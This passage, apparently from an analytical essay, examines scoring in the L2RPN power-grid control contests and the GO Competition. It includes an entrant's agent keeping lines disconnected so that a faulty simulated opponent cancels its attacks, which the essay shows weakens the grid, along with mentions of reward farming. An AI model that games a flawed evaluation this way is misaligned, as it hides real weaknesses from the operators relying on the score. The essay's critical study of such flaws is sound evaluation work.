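The warning score rates an agent's alerts about line failures it could not handle. Artelys explains that a perfect agent should never raise an alert and a poor one should raise them much more often. The renewables score rises as the agent curtails less wind and solar power.

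All three scores have 100 as their top value, but their floors differ, and this changes how much each can matter:

| Part | Weight | Lowest | Highest | Final points it can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 0.60 | -100 | 100 | 120 |
| Warnings | 0.25 | -300 | 100 | 100 |
| Renewables | 0.15 | -100 | 100 | 30 |

Warnings can change the total score by almost as many points as operation can, even though their weight is less than half as large. An agent with perfect scores for operation and renewables but the lowest possible warning score would get 60 + 15 - 75 = 0 for the week. The organizers evidently wanted to penalize agents heavily for misleading the operator about their own limits.

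One operation point counts as much as 2.4 warning points or 4 renewables points. Raising the warning score from 0 to 100 therefore adds as much to the total as 41.7 operation points. In the example week, an agent with a warning score of 100 could tie with one that scored 0 on warnings but kept the power on for about 66 hours longer.

The reasons for adding these goals are fairly clear. Marot presented trustworthy assistants as a new field of research and described an operator's "attention budget" that an assistant should not use up on needless messages. The renewables goal matches the aims of the Paris Region, which co-organized the edition. Serré and colleagues had already cited the region's target of running entirely on renewable energy by 2050.

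The 2023 class also appears to have ended the discount on batteries, because it uses the general cost function instead of the 2022 version. RTE wrote in a comment in the 2022 code that the flat fee applied "instead of depending on the marginal cost", which implies that the general function charges the marginal price. At that price, using the two batteries in the example would cost €8,000, and returning them to their earlier charge would cost another €8,000. Batteries, the cheapest remedy after switching in 2022, would have become the most expensive one a year later, although neither the physics nor what an operator pays had changed.

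### How warnings decided first place

The final test had 208 week-long scenarios, or four years' worth, compared with 24 in each track at NeurIPS 2020. The training data had 832 weeks, or 16 years' worth, spread evenly over the months. If the organizers drew the test weeks the same way, the average score reflects ordinary operation better than the 2020 average did, because the 2020 weeks were hand-picked.

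Artelys published the component scores of the top three entrants. It did not name the other two, but third place went to the French company La Javaness.

| Entrant | Final score | Operation | Warnings | Renewables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 61.13 | 85.10 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 48.97 | 98.10 |
| La Javaness | 60.82 | 59.44 | 46.55 | 90.14 |

The published weights reproduce all three final scores to within rounding. Artelys credits its agent with the top operation score, although the table gives the runner-up a slightly higher one. Compared with the runner-up, Artelys lost 0.25 final points on operation and 1.95 on renewables, and gained 3.04 on warnings. Its lead in warnings raised the final score as much as about 5 more operation points would have, or eight more hours of power in the example week.

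If the organizers had moved 3.4 percentage points of weight from warnings to renewables, the winner and the runner-up would have tied. With any larger shift, the runner-up would have won. The runner-up would also have won, by 69.2 to 66.2, if the organizers had left warnings out of the score.

The organizers used a score like the one in that last comparison the same year, in a second track called Sim2Real. This track tested how well an agent coped with a more realistic simulator, and its score did not count warnings. For comparison, Artelys gives a main-track score of 66.24, which is the average of its operation and renewables scores with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, as in the 2026 contest. On the more realistic simulator, its agent scored 61.74, and 63.29 after retraining.

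Luck could also have decided the order. When the 2020 agents were rerun, their scores varied by 4 to 5 points over 24 weeks, and this variation should shrink to about 1.5 points over 208 weeks. After weighting, the operation part alone would still make the difference between two agents vary by about 1.3 points, more than the 0.85 that separated first from second. This estimate is rough because the grid and the agents were different.

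Accounts differ on who won. Artelys led the final leaderboard, but Krame Kadurha and colleagues call the entry behind La Javaness's agent the winner, and van der Sar and colleagues put La Javaness first and Artelys second. The announcement *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition" (2023)* mentions a grand prize of up to €500,000. The accounts may differ because a jury considered more than the leaderboard, though none of them mentions a jury.

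### What the entrants worked on

Both companies that described their agents put most of their effort into keeping the grid running. Artelys' agent made new changes only when there was congestion to resolve, and it undid them in calm periods. It tried switching first and added redispatching if switching was not enough. It chose the redispatching amounts by solving an optimization problem that weighed the relief of the overloaded lines against costs and carbon emissions.

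La Javaness built a similar agent. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* describes a later version, which also tries switching first and penalizes curtailment most heavily among the remaining remedies. Artelys, too, preferred redispatching to curtailment. The 2022 prices gave agents no reason for this preference, so the renewables score seems to have moved their behavior closer to what an operator would want.

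Neither account explains how its agent decided when to raise an alert, although scores for warnings determined first place. Artelys takes its score as evidence that the agent could predict its own failures. That is probably right, because the runner-up operated the grid equally well but scored 12 points lower on warnings.

But part of the warning score seems to reward survival a second time. The later La Javaness agent came in several variants, which its developers compared on 208 weeks. In one variant, the agents for the grid's three zones acted independently, and in another they took turns in order of priority.

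| Variant | Weeks finished | Final score | Operation | Warnings | Renewables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent zones | 135 | 57.65 | 58.93 | 35.07 | 90.14 |
| Zones in sequence | 150 | 61.33 | 61.50 | 44.61 | 88.56 |

Coordinating the zones raised the final score by 3.7 points, with warnings adding 2.4 and operation 1.5. The developers describe a change in how the agent acted but none in how it issued warnings. An agent that fails less often has fewer failures to predict, so better operation raises both scores. The effective weight of survival was therefore higher than 0.6.

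### Renewable points without a running grid

A high renewables score was the easiest to get without operating the grid well. In the comparison above, the variant that finished fewer weeks got the higher renewables score, 90, even though its grid was blacked out for about 19% of the total time. The score almost certainly did not count the wind and solar power that went unused during those blackouts.

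An agent that never curtails should therefore get close to 100 for renewables, no matter how early it fails. Even the do-nothing baseline should get about 15 final points this way.

This creates an awkward trade-off for an agent that can save the grid only by curtailing heavily. Suppose it finishes the example week with an operation score of 80 but gets the minimum renewables score of -100. Together, these contribute 48 - 15 = 33 points. Another agent curtails nothing and lets the grid collapse a little after the middle of the week. Its operation score is only 30, but it also gets 33 points (18 + 15). If their warnings are equally good, the two agents tie, even though the second left everyone without power for more than three days.

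The top three entrants were far from this extreme case. The runner-up scored 98 on renewables and also had the best operation score, so avoiding curtailment does not seem to have reduced its security much. With renewables supplying about 30% of the energy, an agent could apparently solve most problems without curtailment.

The renewables score is also a rough measure of carbon emissions, which Artelys names as a key concern of the 2023 edition. If an agent relieves a line by lowering the output of a nuclear plant and raising that of a gas plant, emissions rise by as much as if it had curtailed a wind farm and used the same gas plant, but only the curtailment lowers the score.

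### The case for and against a single sum

A competition with a prize needs a ranking, and a weighted sum provides one that every team can check. It also requires the organizers to state their priorities as numbers. A team that knows a warning point is worth 0.25 can decide whether to spend its last week on warnings or on survival. Without a combined score, most teams would probably have kept working on survival alone, as they did in 2020. A fixed formula also serves the broader purposes Marot gives for such contests, which are helping to develop benchmarks and making results reproducible.

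If the organizers or entrants publish the parts of the sum, anyone who disagrees with the weights can apply others to the table of results. La Javaness scored lower than the runner-up on all three parts, so no choice of weights could have put it ahead. Artelys and the runner-up each did better than the other on at least one part, so their order depends on how much a warning is worth compared with a megawatt-hour of wind power.

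The weights do not set a consistent price for any of the goals. One renewables point is worth a quarter of an operation point. In the example week, that corresponds to about €189,000 of operating cost for an agent that scores between 0 and 80 on operation, but only €336 for an agent above 80. This gap is a side effect of adding simple weights to a cost scale that was already very uneven.

A weighted average can also hide failures that an operator would consider disqualifying. La Javaness's agent earned a final score of 60.82 even though it caused a blackout in 68 of the 208 weeks. Similarly, if an agent's warning score drops from 100 to a catastrophic -300 in a single week, its average over the whole test falls by less than half a point.

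Grid operators usually treat security as a condition to meet before they consider cost. N-1 security requires a grid to withstand the loss of a line, and no amount of renewable energy makes up for failing to do so. A contest could similarly require a minimum score on each part and rank only the agents that pass. But the minimum would be as debatable as the weights. A minimum of 50 on warnings would have eliminated everyone in the top three except Artelys, while a minimum of 45 would have eliminated none of them.

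## The 2026 challenge: disconnecting lines to prevent simulated attacks

The 2026 contest used a version of the Paris Region grid, with the same 118 substations, three regions and week-long scenarios. Its organizer, AI4REALNET, develops software to help people run power grids, railways and air traffic. Bessa's *AINETUS* puts the project's budget at about €4 million and lists the grid operators RTE and TenneT among its partners.

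One of the five top-ranked entries came from Krame Kadurha and colleagues at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. They found that their agent could prevent almost all of the opponent's attacks by disconnecting one line in each region.

### The 2023 score without the warnings

The score for each scenario was

score = 0.8 × operation score + 0.2 × low-carbon score

Both parts run from -100 to 100. The operation score uses the cost anchors from 2020, and the low-carbon score rises with the share of available wind and solar energy that the grid uses. An agent that finishes a week with ordinary energy losses and no curtailment should therefore get about 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 100 = 84 points.

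These are the 2023 weights without the warning score, rescaled to add up to 1.

The 2026 challenge left out the warnings, so teams gained nothing by working on predictions of agent failures. The omission is surprising for this organizer, because Bessa, who coordinates the project, stresses that humans remain accountable for critical infrastructure and lists a tool for predicting such failures among the project's own software.

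Teams developed their agents against 208 hidden validation weeks, and the final test used a separate hidden set of 208 weeks. The challenge also had a retraining step, in which an agent could adjust its own settings using training data from the organizers.

The Amsterdam team's agent contains no neural network. When it predicts a serious overload, it collects possible actions from a library of 907 substation rewirings and from an optimization program for redispatching, curtailment and batteries. It simulates each action ten minutes ahead and picks the one that minimizes an objective consisting mainly of overload penalties. The team also tried learned components, but none measurably improved the agent, and a network trained to choose actions directly did worse after training than before.

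Among actions that clear every overload, the agent ranks highest the one with the largest sum of squared margins, apart from small penalties for curtailment and redispatching. It therefore ranks having two lines loaded at 95% and 25% above having both at 60%. RTE's documentation mistakenly gave the same sum of squared margins as the formula for the 2019 score.

### How the opponent gives up

The opponent can attack 22 of the grid's 186 lines: six in one region, ten in another and six in the third. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Opponent.geometricOpponentMultiArea* shows how the simulator runs a separate opponent for each region, so all three can lose a line at the same time.

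At the start of a week, each regional opponent draws a secret attack schedule. Krame Kadurha and colleagues report an average of 30 hours without an attack, followed by a two-hour attack, which works out to about five attacks per region in a week, or 16 over the whole grid.

When an attack is due, the opponent checks the attackable lines in its region. If all are in service, it picks one at random, with the most heavily loaded line four times as likely to be picked as the least loaded. If any line is already out of service, it cancels the attack.

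After cancelling an attack, the opponent does not restart its countdown, so it moves on to the next scheduled attack five minutes later. If the line is still out, it cancels that attack too, and it continues until the schedule is empty. Suppose a region has attacks scheduled for hours 20, 55, 85, 120 and 150, and one of its attackable lines is out of service at hour 20 and returns half an hour later. The opponent cancels all five attacks in the first 20 minutes, and the region faces no more attacks for the rest of the week.

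The agent cannot see the schedule, so it keeps one line per region disconnected for as long as it can. The team chose the three lines beforehand, looking in each region for the line whose loss would put the least strain on the others on average. It ruled out any line whose removal would split the grid or leave another attackable line as the only link between two parts of it.

During a scenario, the agent opens these lines as soon as the most heavily loaded line on the grid is at or below 95% of its limit. It simulates most of its other actions first but not this one, so it may open a line when doing so is unsafe. As long as nothing is overloaded, it also keeps a line disconnected if that line is the only attackable one out of service in its region.

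The simulator's public code has a different rule. In RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Opponent.geometricOpponent*, the opponent cancels an attack only if all the attackable lines in the region are out of service. If one line is out, the opponent attacks another. The agent would have to disconnect all 22 lines to get the same protection under that rule.

The team's attack counts fit the rule the team describes, so the challenge probably ran a different version of the code from the public one. The organizers may have changed the rule on purpose, to avoid attacking a region that already had a line out for maintenance, which would go beyond N-1 security. But the rapid cancelling of the remaining attacks looks like an accident. The public code has the same fault, although there it takes effect only when every attackable line is out.

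### What the tactic was worth

Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran several versions of their agent on the same 764 local scenarios, with the same attack schedules. They also ran two simple agents for reference.

| Agent | Weeks finished | Attacks carried out | Attacks per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 706 | 62 | 0.08 |
| Without opening lines in advance | 679 | 2,378 | 3.1 |
| Do-nothing | 152 | 1,226 | 1.6 |
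| Reconnection only | 92 | 3,513 | 4.6 |

Opening the lines prevented 97% of the attacks and reduced the number of failed weeks from 85 to 58. The only component that mattered more was an optimization program published by RTE. Without it, the agent finished 631 weeks.

The full agent finished 60 weeks that the version without the tactic failed, and failed 33 that the other version finished, which gives the difference of 27 weeks. If the tactic made no difference, these 93 weeks should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.7% of the time (p = 0.007).

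The 33 weeks rescued by removing the tactic suggest that it also does harm, presumably because a grid with three lines disconnected is less able to handle other problems. This is not proof, because any change to the agent alters the course of a week, and removing other components also rescued some weeks, though never more than 25.

The version without the tactic still benefited from the opponent's rule. It did not open lines in advance, but it also would not reconnect the last disconnected line in a region. After an attack disconnected a line, the agent usually left it disconnected, which blocked further attacks there. This would explain why it faced only about three attacks per week, or one per region, when the schedules contained about 16.

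The experiment therefore compares weeks with almost no attacks to weeks with a few. An agent that restored every line promptly would have faced many more, and nobody has reported how often the tested agent would have survived them. The team says that the attack counts measure exposure to attacks, not how well the agent withstands them. Still, finishing 89% of the weeks with three attacks in each is respectable, and more informative for an operator than finishing 92% with hardly any.

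The tactic probably added little to the team's score. At the same rate, it would save about seven of 208 weeks. Based on the example week used for the 2020 score, finishing a week instead of losing the grid at a random moment is worth about 50 points, so saving seven weeks would raise the average by less than 2 points. Without the other teams' scores, it is impossible to tell whether that changed the ranking.

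### When restoring a line makes things worse

The agent that only reconnects lines finished 92 weeks, fewer than the 152 finished by an agent that never acts. Grid operators routinely restore lines after a fault, and in the 2020 robustness track an agent that only reconnected lines did better than one that never acted.

The opponent's rule reversed this. The do-nothing agent never reconnects a line, so after the first attack in a region, one line there stays out of service and the opponent cancels its later attacks on that region. The do-nothing agent can therefore suffer at most three attacks in a week. The reconnecting agent restores each line as soon as it can, which makes the region a target again. It suffered nearly three times as many attacks as the do-nothing agent, although it failed in more of the weeks.

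An agent trained by trial and error on these scenarios could easily learn to leave lines out of service after a fault. That habit would be dangerous on a real grid, where having a line out of service does not stop a storm.

The rule lets the do-nothing agent survive longer. This shifts the zero point of the operation scale, so every other agent scores lower for the same survival time.

### Fair play against a faulty opponent

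The team broke no rule, since agents were allowed to open one line per region in each step, and opening a line is a normal way to redirect power. The team had also studied the opponent by running it on the team's own computers, much as the 2020 teams trained against the program that would attack them in the test. The team then openly described the tactic and its dependence on this rule, which makes it possible to correct the scenarios.

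But the tactic works against the purpose of having an opponent. According to Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling*, the opponent is a practical substitute for checking N-1 security. Ideally, it would always attack the line whose loss is worst for the agent, so that an agent that survived could be trusted to survive the loss of any other line. Such an opponent is very hard to build, so actual opponents choose lines by a rule of thumb. With the 2026 opponent, an agent could avoid the check by disconnecting lines, which weakens the grid.

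In the 2026 challenge, opening lines in advance reduced the number of attacks but did not make the agent better at handling them. Huawei's preparation for the 2020 attacks had at least made its agent better at handling the loss of a line.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues warn that an attacker who could choose another line might exploit the agent's loss of redundancy. An ordinary fault on another line could cause the same problem. The team checked that disconnecting none of its three chosen lines would leave another attackable line as a sole link, but it did not check this for the 164 lines that the opponent never attacks, any of which lightning could strike.

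Disconnecting lines to prevent attacks was a legitimate way to play the competition, and the fault lies in the scenarios. Other parts of the same agent would be useful in a real control room. One checks up to an hour ahead for scheduled outages and rearranges the grid if its current layout could not withstand them. Without this part, the agent finished 689 weeks instead of 706.

The organizers could fix the opponent by letting it pick another line when one is out, as the public code already does, and then rerun the submitted agents to see which ones had depended on the old rule. The team proposes going further and using attackers that have their own objectives and resources and adapt their timing and targets to cause the most damage. Even a fairly crude adaptive attacker would soon learn to target regions where a line is already out.

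### More weeks finished, fewer points

The Amsterdam agent finished 184 of the 208 validation weeks and scored 72.93. In the final test it finished 189 weeks but scored only 64.39. Krame Kadurha and colleagues have not isolated the cause.

The final test scored 8.5 points worse on the leaderboard, even though the grid collapsed in 19 weeks instead of 24. An operator would see that as a slight improvement, but the five-week difference could easily be luck, and 19 collapses in four years' worth of weeks would be unacceptable regardless.

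One possible explanation is that the final test contained more weeks that the do-nothing agent also finishes. Under the 2020 rule, an agent that finishes such a week with the same losses as the do-nothing agent gets 0 operation points instead of 80. If the 2026 contest kept this rule, the week counts as about 20 points in the average instead of 84. A calmer set of weeks would then increase the number of finished weeks while lowering the score.

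We can roughly estimate how many such weeks this would take by assuming that the agent scores 84 for finishing an ordinary week, 20 for finishing one that the do-nothing agent also finishes, and 40 on average for a week it fails.

| | Validation | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks finished | 184 | 189 |
| Expected score if do-nothing failed every week | 78.9 | 80.0 |
| Actual score | 72.93 | 64.39 |
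| Weeks that do-nothing would have to finish | 19 | 51 |

These numbers are plausible on their own, at 9% of the validation weeks and 25% of the final weeks, given that do-nothing finished 20% of the local scenarios. But if the organizers had drawn both sets at random from the same pool, the chance of such a large difference would be far below one in a thousand. This can be the whole explanation only if they chose or generated the two sets differently.

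Weeks in which the do-nothing baseline fails late could also contribute, because ordinary operating costs then weigh more heavily. In the 2020 example week, an agent that redispatches 100 MW throughout gets 78.2 operation points if the baseline fails a quarter of the way through. If the baseline lasts until step 1,900 of 2,016, the same run gets only 56.8, which lowers the 2026 score for that week by 17 points.

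More curtailment is a less likely cause of the drop, because the average low-carbon score would have had to fall by 43 points to account for all of it. That score could have fallen somewhat if the final weeks had more wind and solar power than the lines could carry.

The failed weeks are too few to explain much. Even if the agent failed earlier in the final test, those 19 weeks would have had to score roughly 100 points lower on average than the failed validation weeks.

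The separate operation and low-carbon scores for both phases would narrow this down, and the do-nothing agent's survival times would show whether the first explanation is right. A team cannot tell from the combined score alone whether its agent got worse or its test weeks got easier.

### What 33 evaluations do to a validation score

The validation score was probably also a little too high. The team ran 33 evaluations of 14 agent variants on the validation weeks and used the results to decide which mechanisms to keep. Some of the apparent improvement must have been luck with those particular weeks, as with the 2020 team whose score fell about 10 points between validation and test.

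We can estimate the size of the effect from one comparison in the paper. Two versions of the agent differed by 0.78 points over the 208 weeks, with a paired t (the difference divided by its standard error) of 0.58. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 1.3 points, which implies just under 1 point for each version. If all 14 variants had been equally good, the best would have scored about 1.6 points above its true level by luck, or about 2 points with 33 independent attempts.

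The real effect may be smaller, because some variants were presumably better than others and the team had reasons besides the score for keeping a mechanism. Selection could then explain at most about a quarter of the drop. Overfitting should also have reduced the number of finished weeks in the final test, but that number went up.

The final score is still the fairer measure of the agent, since the team could not tune anything on those weeks. The team calculated the agent's ratio of score to computing time from the validation score, so the same caveat applies to the claim that this ratio was the second best among the top five.

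The retraining step gives a more extreme example of luck in a small sample. The agent had one hour to compare its three chosen lines with an alternative set, enough time for ten training weeks. In the validation phase, the alternative led by 16.5 points on those ten weeks, passed a significance test, and replaced the original set. Over all 208 validation weeks, however, it gained only the 0.78 points mentioned above, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the final phase, the same alternative trailed by 4.2 points, so the agent kept its original lines. The agent may therefore have held different lines open in the two phases, but a difference of less than a point cannot account for a drop of 8.5 points.

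## What grid operators require and the scores left out

An operator can keep the power on all week and still do the job badly. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of standard training tasks built on Grid2Op, describes some of the requirements a real control room has to meet. Its authors include staff of the grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO in Britain and 50Hertz in Germany, and two of them also organized L2RPN.

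### One score for a safe grid and an unsafe one

N-1 security is the rule most at odds with the L2RPN scores. It applies before anything has failed, but a weakness affects the scores only after a failure.

Suppose four identical lines, A to D, bring 240 MW into a city, and each can carry 100 MW. The city's substation feeds a northern and a southern district, which use 120 MW each. The operator can connect all four lines and both districts to one busbar, or split the substation so that A and B feed only the north while C and D feed only the south. Every line carries 60 MW either way.

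| | Joined | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of each line | 60% | 60% |
| Points under the 2019 formula | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Cost under the 2020 formula | Energy losses | The same energy losses |
| Loading of line B after A fails | 80% | 120% |

If line A fails in the joined substation, the other three carry 80 MW each and nothing else happens. In the split one, C and D can't take any of A's load, so B must carry all 120 MW. Unless the agent reacts, B disconnects a few steps later and the north loses its supply, which is a game over.

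The agent has ten or fifteen minutes to rejoin the busbars, so it may still be able to recover from the split state. But if it split them shortly before the fault, the cooldown may prevent it from rejoining them.

The L2RPN scores rewarded the safer arrangement only if one of these lines failed. If none of them was on the opponent's list, leaving the substation split did not lower an agent's score. The cost scores also penalized any precaution that required redispatching. In the 2026 AI4REALNET contest, the agent built by Krame Kadurha and colleagues avoided almost all the attacks by keeping one line per region disconnected.

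### Other standards of a control room

Operators do everything they can to prevent lines from overheating, according to Marchesini and colleagues. But from 2020 on, a brief overload lowered an L2RPN agent's score only through the extra energy losses.

The rules limited how often an agent could switch equipment, but the score did not penalize switching. A fair penalty would be hard to set, since Marchesini and colleagues report that experts disagree about how often equipment can switch without wearing out. Real substations also have restrictions that the simulator lacks. For example, operators cannot connect every element to every busbar.

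*GO Competition Challenge 3* (Holzer, Elbert et al., 2024), a paper on an American grid planning contest, describes another obstacle. Before opening or closing a line, engineers have to study whether the switch would upset the grid's dynamic behavior, meaning its response in the first moments afterwards. An L2RPN agent sees only the settled flows at five-minute intervals.

The scores also ignored voltage. Voltage outside its permitted range can damage equipment and set off cascading failures. Operators control it with reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth without doing net work. The omission partly reflects current practice. Holzer and colleagues explain that planners usually schedule power plants with a simplified model that leaves out voltage, then rely on fixed equipment and automatic controls to correct it later. They expect correcting voltages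 this way to become harder as wind and solar power make the flows more varied.

When a grid cannot supply everyone, its operators can cut off some customers to save the rest. L2RPN agents could not do this, and the simulator ended the run if any demand went unmet. In the example week used for the 2020 score, with 1,000 MW of demand, cutting off 20 MW for two hours would cost €19,200 at the score's own price for unserved energy. If the same 20 MW went unserved halfway through the week, the score charged for all of the grid's demand for the rest of the week, which came to about €40 million, or 2,100 times as much.

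The scores also left out restoration. After a real blackout, operators restart power plants and reconnect the grid piece by piece, and the harm depends on how quickly they do this. In L2RPN, the length of a blackout depended only on how much of the scenario was left, so a grid that would be easy to restart earned no extra points.

Staff also need to understand what an agent recommends. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, converted a trained neural network into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions with 100 possible endpoints. The tree first checks which busbar a particular element is connected to. One branch covers almost 90% of the samples and always recommends the same rewiring of one substation. An engineer can read such a rule and object to it. The L2RPN scores did not reward interpretability, although in 2021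 and 2023 they rewarded warnings, which at least help staff decide when to distrust an agent.

### Reasons for leaving things out

Some of the simplifications kept the contests solvable, such as leaving line failures out of the 2019 contest and limiting the 2020 attacks to ten lines. Others kept the scoring simple, such as treating blackouts as permanent.

Another aim was to attract machine-learning researchers who know little about power systems. Marchesini and colleagues call their benchmark a first step and say that agents for real control rooms will need more realistic simulators.

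Computing time is another reason, at least for leaving out N-1 security. The 118-substation grid has 186 lines, so checking the loss of each one at every step of a week takes about 375,000 extra power-flow calculations. An agent comparing 100 possible actions this way would need 100 times as many. In 2020, an agent had about 37 milliseconds per step.

This justifies not requiring agents to run the full check, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the check out of the score. The organizers could have sampled steps from each finished run and counted how many line failures the grid would have withstood. Marchesini and colleagues now recommend replacing random attacks with tests of every possible failure or with opponents designed for the particular agent.

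### Teaching agents to expect an outage

One way to build N-1 security into an agent is to make it simulate failures before it acts. The modified Huawei agent in *Managing power grids through topology actions* did this and scored somewhat higher than the original, though other factors may also have contributed.

Researchers can also disconnect lines during training and let the agent learn from the consequences. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* compared agents trained with and without an opponent on a grid of five substations. The study used 20 scenarios, kept two of them out of training, and trained each type of agent five times. It measured how many training steps an agent needed before it could complete a scenario in every evaluation from then on.

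With one way of representing the grid, agents needed about 1.6 million steps in most scenarios without an opponent, and about 0.11 million with one. The spread of the results suggests that one of the five runs without an opponent never became reliable, which the study counts as 6 million steps, while the other four took roughly half a million each. Excluding that run, training with outages would still be four or five times faster.

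These evaluations had no opponent, so the result shows that practice with outages helped agents cope with ordinary weeks, but not how many outages they could withstand. The study also lists a violation of the N-1 rule among the events that end a Grid2Op run, but the contest rules include no such condition.

A third approach gives the agent information about outages directly. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) tested ten ways of describing the 14-substation grid to a neural network. One used, for each pair of lines, the share of the first line's power that would move to the second if the first failed. Agents with this description finished 94.8% of the test episodes, compared with 96.7% for agents that saw only a compact map of the current connections. Adding the outage information to a more detailed map raised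 the share of episodes finished from 86.7% to 92.4%.

The comparison probably understates the value to an operator of knowing where power would flow after a sudden failure. RL2Grid lists the 14-substation grid as having no opponent. If the test episodes had none either, this knowledge could help an agent only with overloads and planned outages.

### How researchers measured agents in 2025 and 2026

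Several recent studies judge agents mainly by survival, which is easy to compute and compare and doesn't depend on prices or anchors. Degenkolb and colleagues report both the share of episodes finished and the share of time steps survived, which together give more information than either alone. Agents with the compact map finished 96.7% of episodes and survived 99.3% of steps, compared with 96.2% and 97.6% for agents with the standard Grid2Op representation. The failure rates are almost the same, but if all episodes were equally long, a failed episode lost about a fifth of its length with the compact map and nearly two thirds with the standard representation.

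A survival count doesn't show how an agent reached the end of an episode. Dmitruka and Freivalds ran their agents on 100 held-out episodes of up to three weeks each. The decision tree finished 59, the neural network it came from finished 37, and an agent that did nothing finished 3. In one of the episodes the tree finished, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. That episode counts as a complete success, but an operator would want an explanation. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend adding checks for line failures and a cautious fallback before anyone uses such a tree.

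*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) reports reward and decision time as well as survival. Its agent predicts which actions carry the least risk of an overload and considers only those. On the 14-substation grid, the agent survived all 2,017 steps, as did a program that simulated every action. Both earned about 63 points per step, but so did a simpler agent that failed earlier, so the rewards add little information.

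The methods do differ in decision time. On the 36-substation grid, the new agent earned 94.6% of the exhaustive program's reward and took 0.9 milliseconds per step, compared with the program's 184 milliseconds. An operator with five minutes to decide could wait 184 milliseconds, so the speed matters mainly on larger grids, or if the agent uses the time saved to check more outages.

The L2RPN score can also serve as a second opinion on an agent trained with a different reward. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents* used it to look for "reward farming", in which an agent maximizes its reward at the expense of everything else that matters. This is a sensible precaution, but here the two measures were very similar. The training reward simplifies to

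reward per step = consumption / generation

The reward combines survival with energy losses. The agent receives a reward of 0.98 for a step in which 2% of the energy is lost in the lines, and nothing more once the grid has collapsed. The L2RPN score also combined these two factors, because agents in this experiment had no redispatching costs.

The researchers had in effect removed the limit on how many lines and substations an agent could change at once. Neither the reward nor the score penalized switching, so an agent could have rewired the entire grid every time the cooldown expired without either measure showing it.

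RL2Grid adds explicit safety constraints, which it keeps separate from the reward. The first forbids unmet demand and splitting the grid into islands. The second limits a running total:

overload total = sum over all steps and lines of (1 if the line is overloaded + 1 if an overload has disconnected it)

The agent has to keep this total below a fixed threshold. On the 14-substation grid, Marchesini and colleagues tested a learning method that keeps raising the penalty while the agent breaks a constraint. The agents survived poorly and still often exceeded the thresholds. Their overloads were worse than those of agents trained without constraints, probably because the constraints made it harder to learn anything useful.

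A single combined score might have concealed that failure. But the first constraint adds little to survival, since unmet demand and islands already end the run. The second counts a line at 101% of its limit the same as one at 150%. Neither measures N-1 security, and in the four-line example both arrangements have a total of zero until a line fails.

The tasks are hard even without constraints. On the 118-substation grid with maintenance, outages and batteries, a standard learning algorithm called PPO kept the power on for 4% of a month. This rose to 18% when a rule made it do nothing while all lines were below 95% of their limits, and to 28% when the rule also restored the original wiring in calm periods.

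*MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several agents that each control part of the grid and may see only part of it, which is closer to how neighboring control rooms work. Current methods struggle with these tasks too.

### A contest that puts a price on every violation

The Grid Optimization (GO) Competition takes a different approach to many of these problems. ARPA-E, the energy research agency of the US Department of Energy, has run three main challenges. Entrants submit a program that receives the data for a grid and computes a plan for operating it. In the third challenge, the plan covers a period of between a few hours and ten days. Leaving out some details, its score is

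score = value of the electricity supplied − operating costs − penalties for violated limits − penalty for the worst outage − average penalty over all outages

The organizers calculate the last two terms by removing each listed line in turn and adding up the resulting overloads. In the four-line example, suppose each megawatt-hour above a line's limit costs €1,000, and the limits stay the same after an outage. With the substation joined, there is no penalty. With it split, losing any line pushes another line 20 MW over its limit, so the worst and the average penalty are both €20,000 an hour. The unsafe arrangement therefore costs €40,000 an hour even if no line ever fails.

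This avoids the main weakness of the L2RPN opponent. A program could not escape the test by opening a line in advance, because that would make only the loss of that line harmless, and all the other outages would still count. Switching also lowers the score. Supplying less electricity lowers it in proportion to the value of the electricity not supplied, so a small shortfall does not count as a total blackout, and a failure late in the period is not penalized less than an early one. Voltage must stay within its limits.

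Aravena, Molzahn and colleagues (2022) explain in *Recent Developments in Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* why the first challenge penalized most violations instead of rejecting plans that contained them. If a company's planning software fails, the operators still need a plan and will use the best one available. Automatic controls also partly correct small imbalances between supply and demand. A program that returned nothing usable received the score of a crude fallback plan based on a given operating point.

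The final test of that challenge had 352 problems, including 12 from three real grids whose data the organizers kept confidential. Teams received only an overall score for these 12. Some of the other grids were also new to the teams, whereas an L2RPN team could spend months learning which switches work on one network, so the GO test is a better check of whether a method works on other grids. But real operators spend years on the same grid, and Aravena and colleagues list as a drawback of the contest that teams had limited opportunity to compute in advance.

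### What the prices and rankings distort

Because the scoring penalizes insecurity instead of forbidding it, the highest-scoring plan leaves the grid insecure whenever securing it would cost more than the penalty. No operator bound by N-1 security could accept such a plan. Holzer and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties allow small violations. In the real-time problems, the penalty for the worst outage reached about 1% of the total score in a few cases. Most of the score is the value of the electricity supplied, and generation typically costs no more than a tenth of the total, so 1% of the score can equal 10% or more of the generation cost.

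The first challenge also used only the average penalty over all outages (ARPA-E, 2018), so a large penalty for one outage could have little effect on the cost of a plan. With 2,000 outages on the list, a $1 million penalty for one of them would add at most $500. The third challenge corrects this with a term for the worst outage.

If organizers add up dollar values across grids of different sizes, the largest grids dominate the total. The first challenge therefore used a geometric mean in half of its divisions, so that a 1% saving counted equally on a small grid and a large one. The other half rewarded programs that stayed close to the best result on many problems. Most teams did not change their programs for the second method, which proved nearly equivalent to the first.

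The third challenge did use plain sums for three of its divisions. In the other three, under the rules of ARPA-E (2022), the organizers ranked teams by how often they had found the best plan, using the same runs. The two methods gave very different pictures of some teams:

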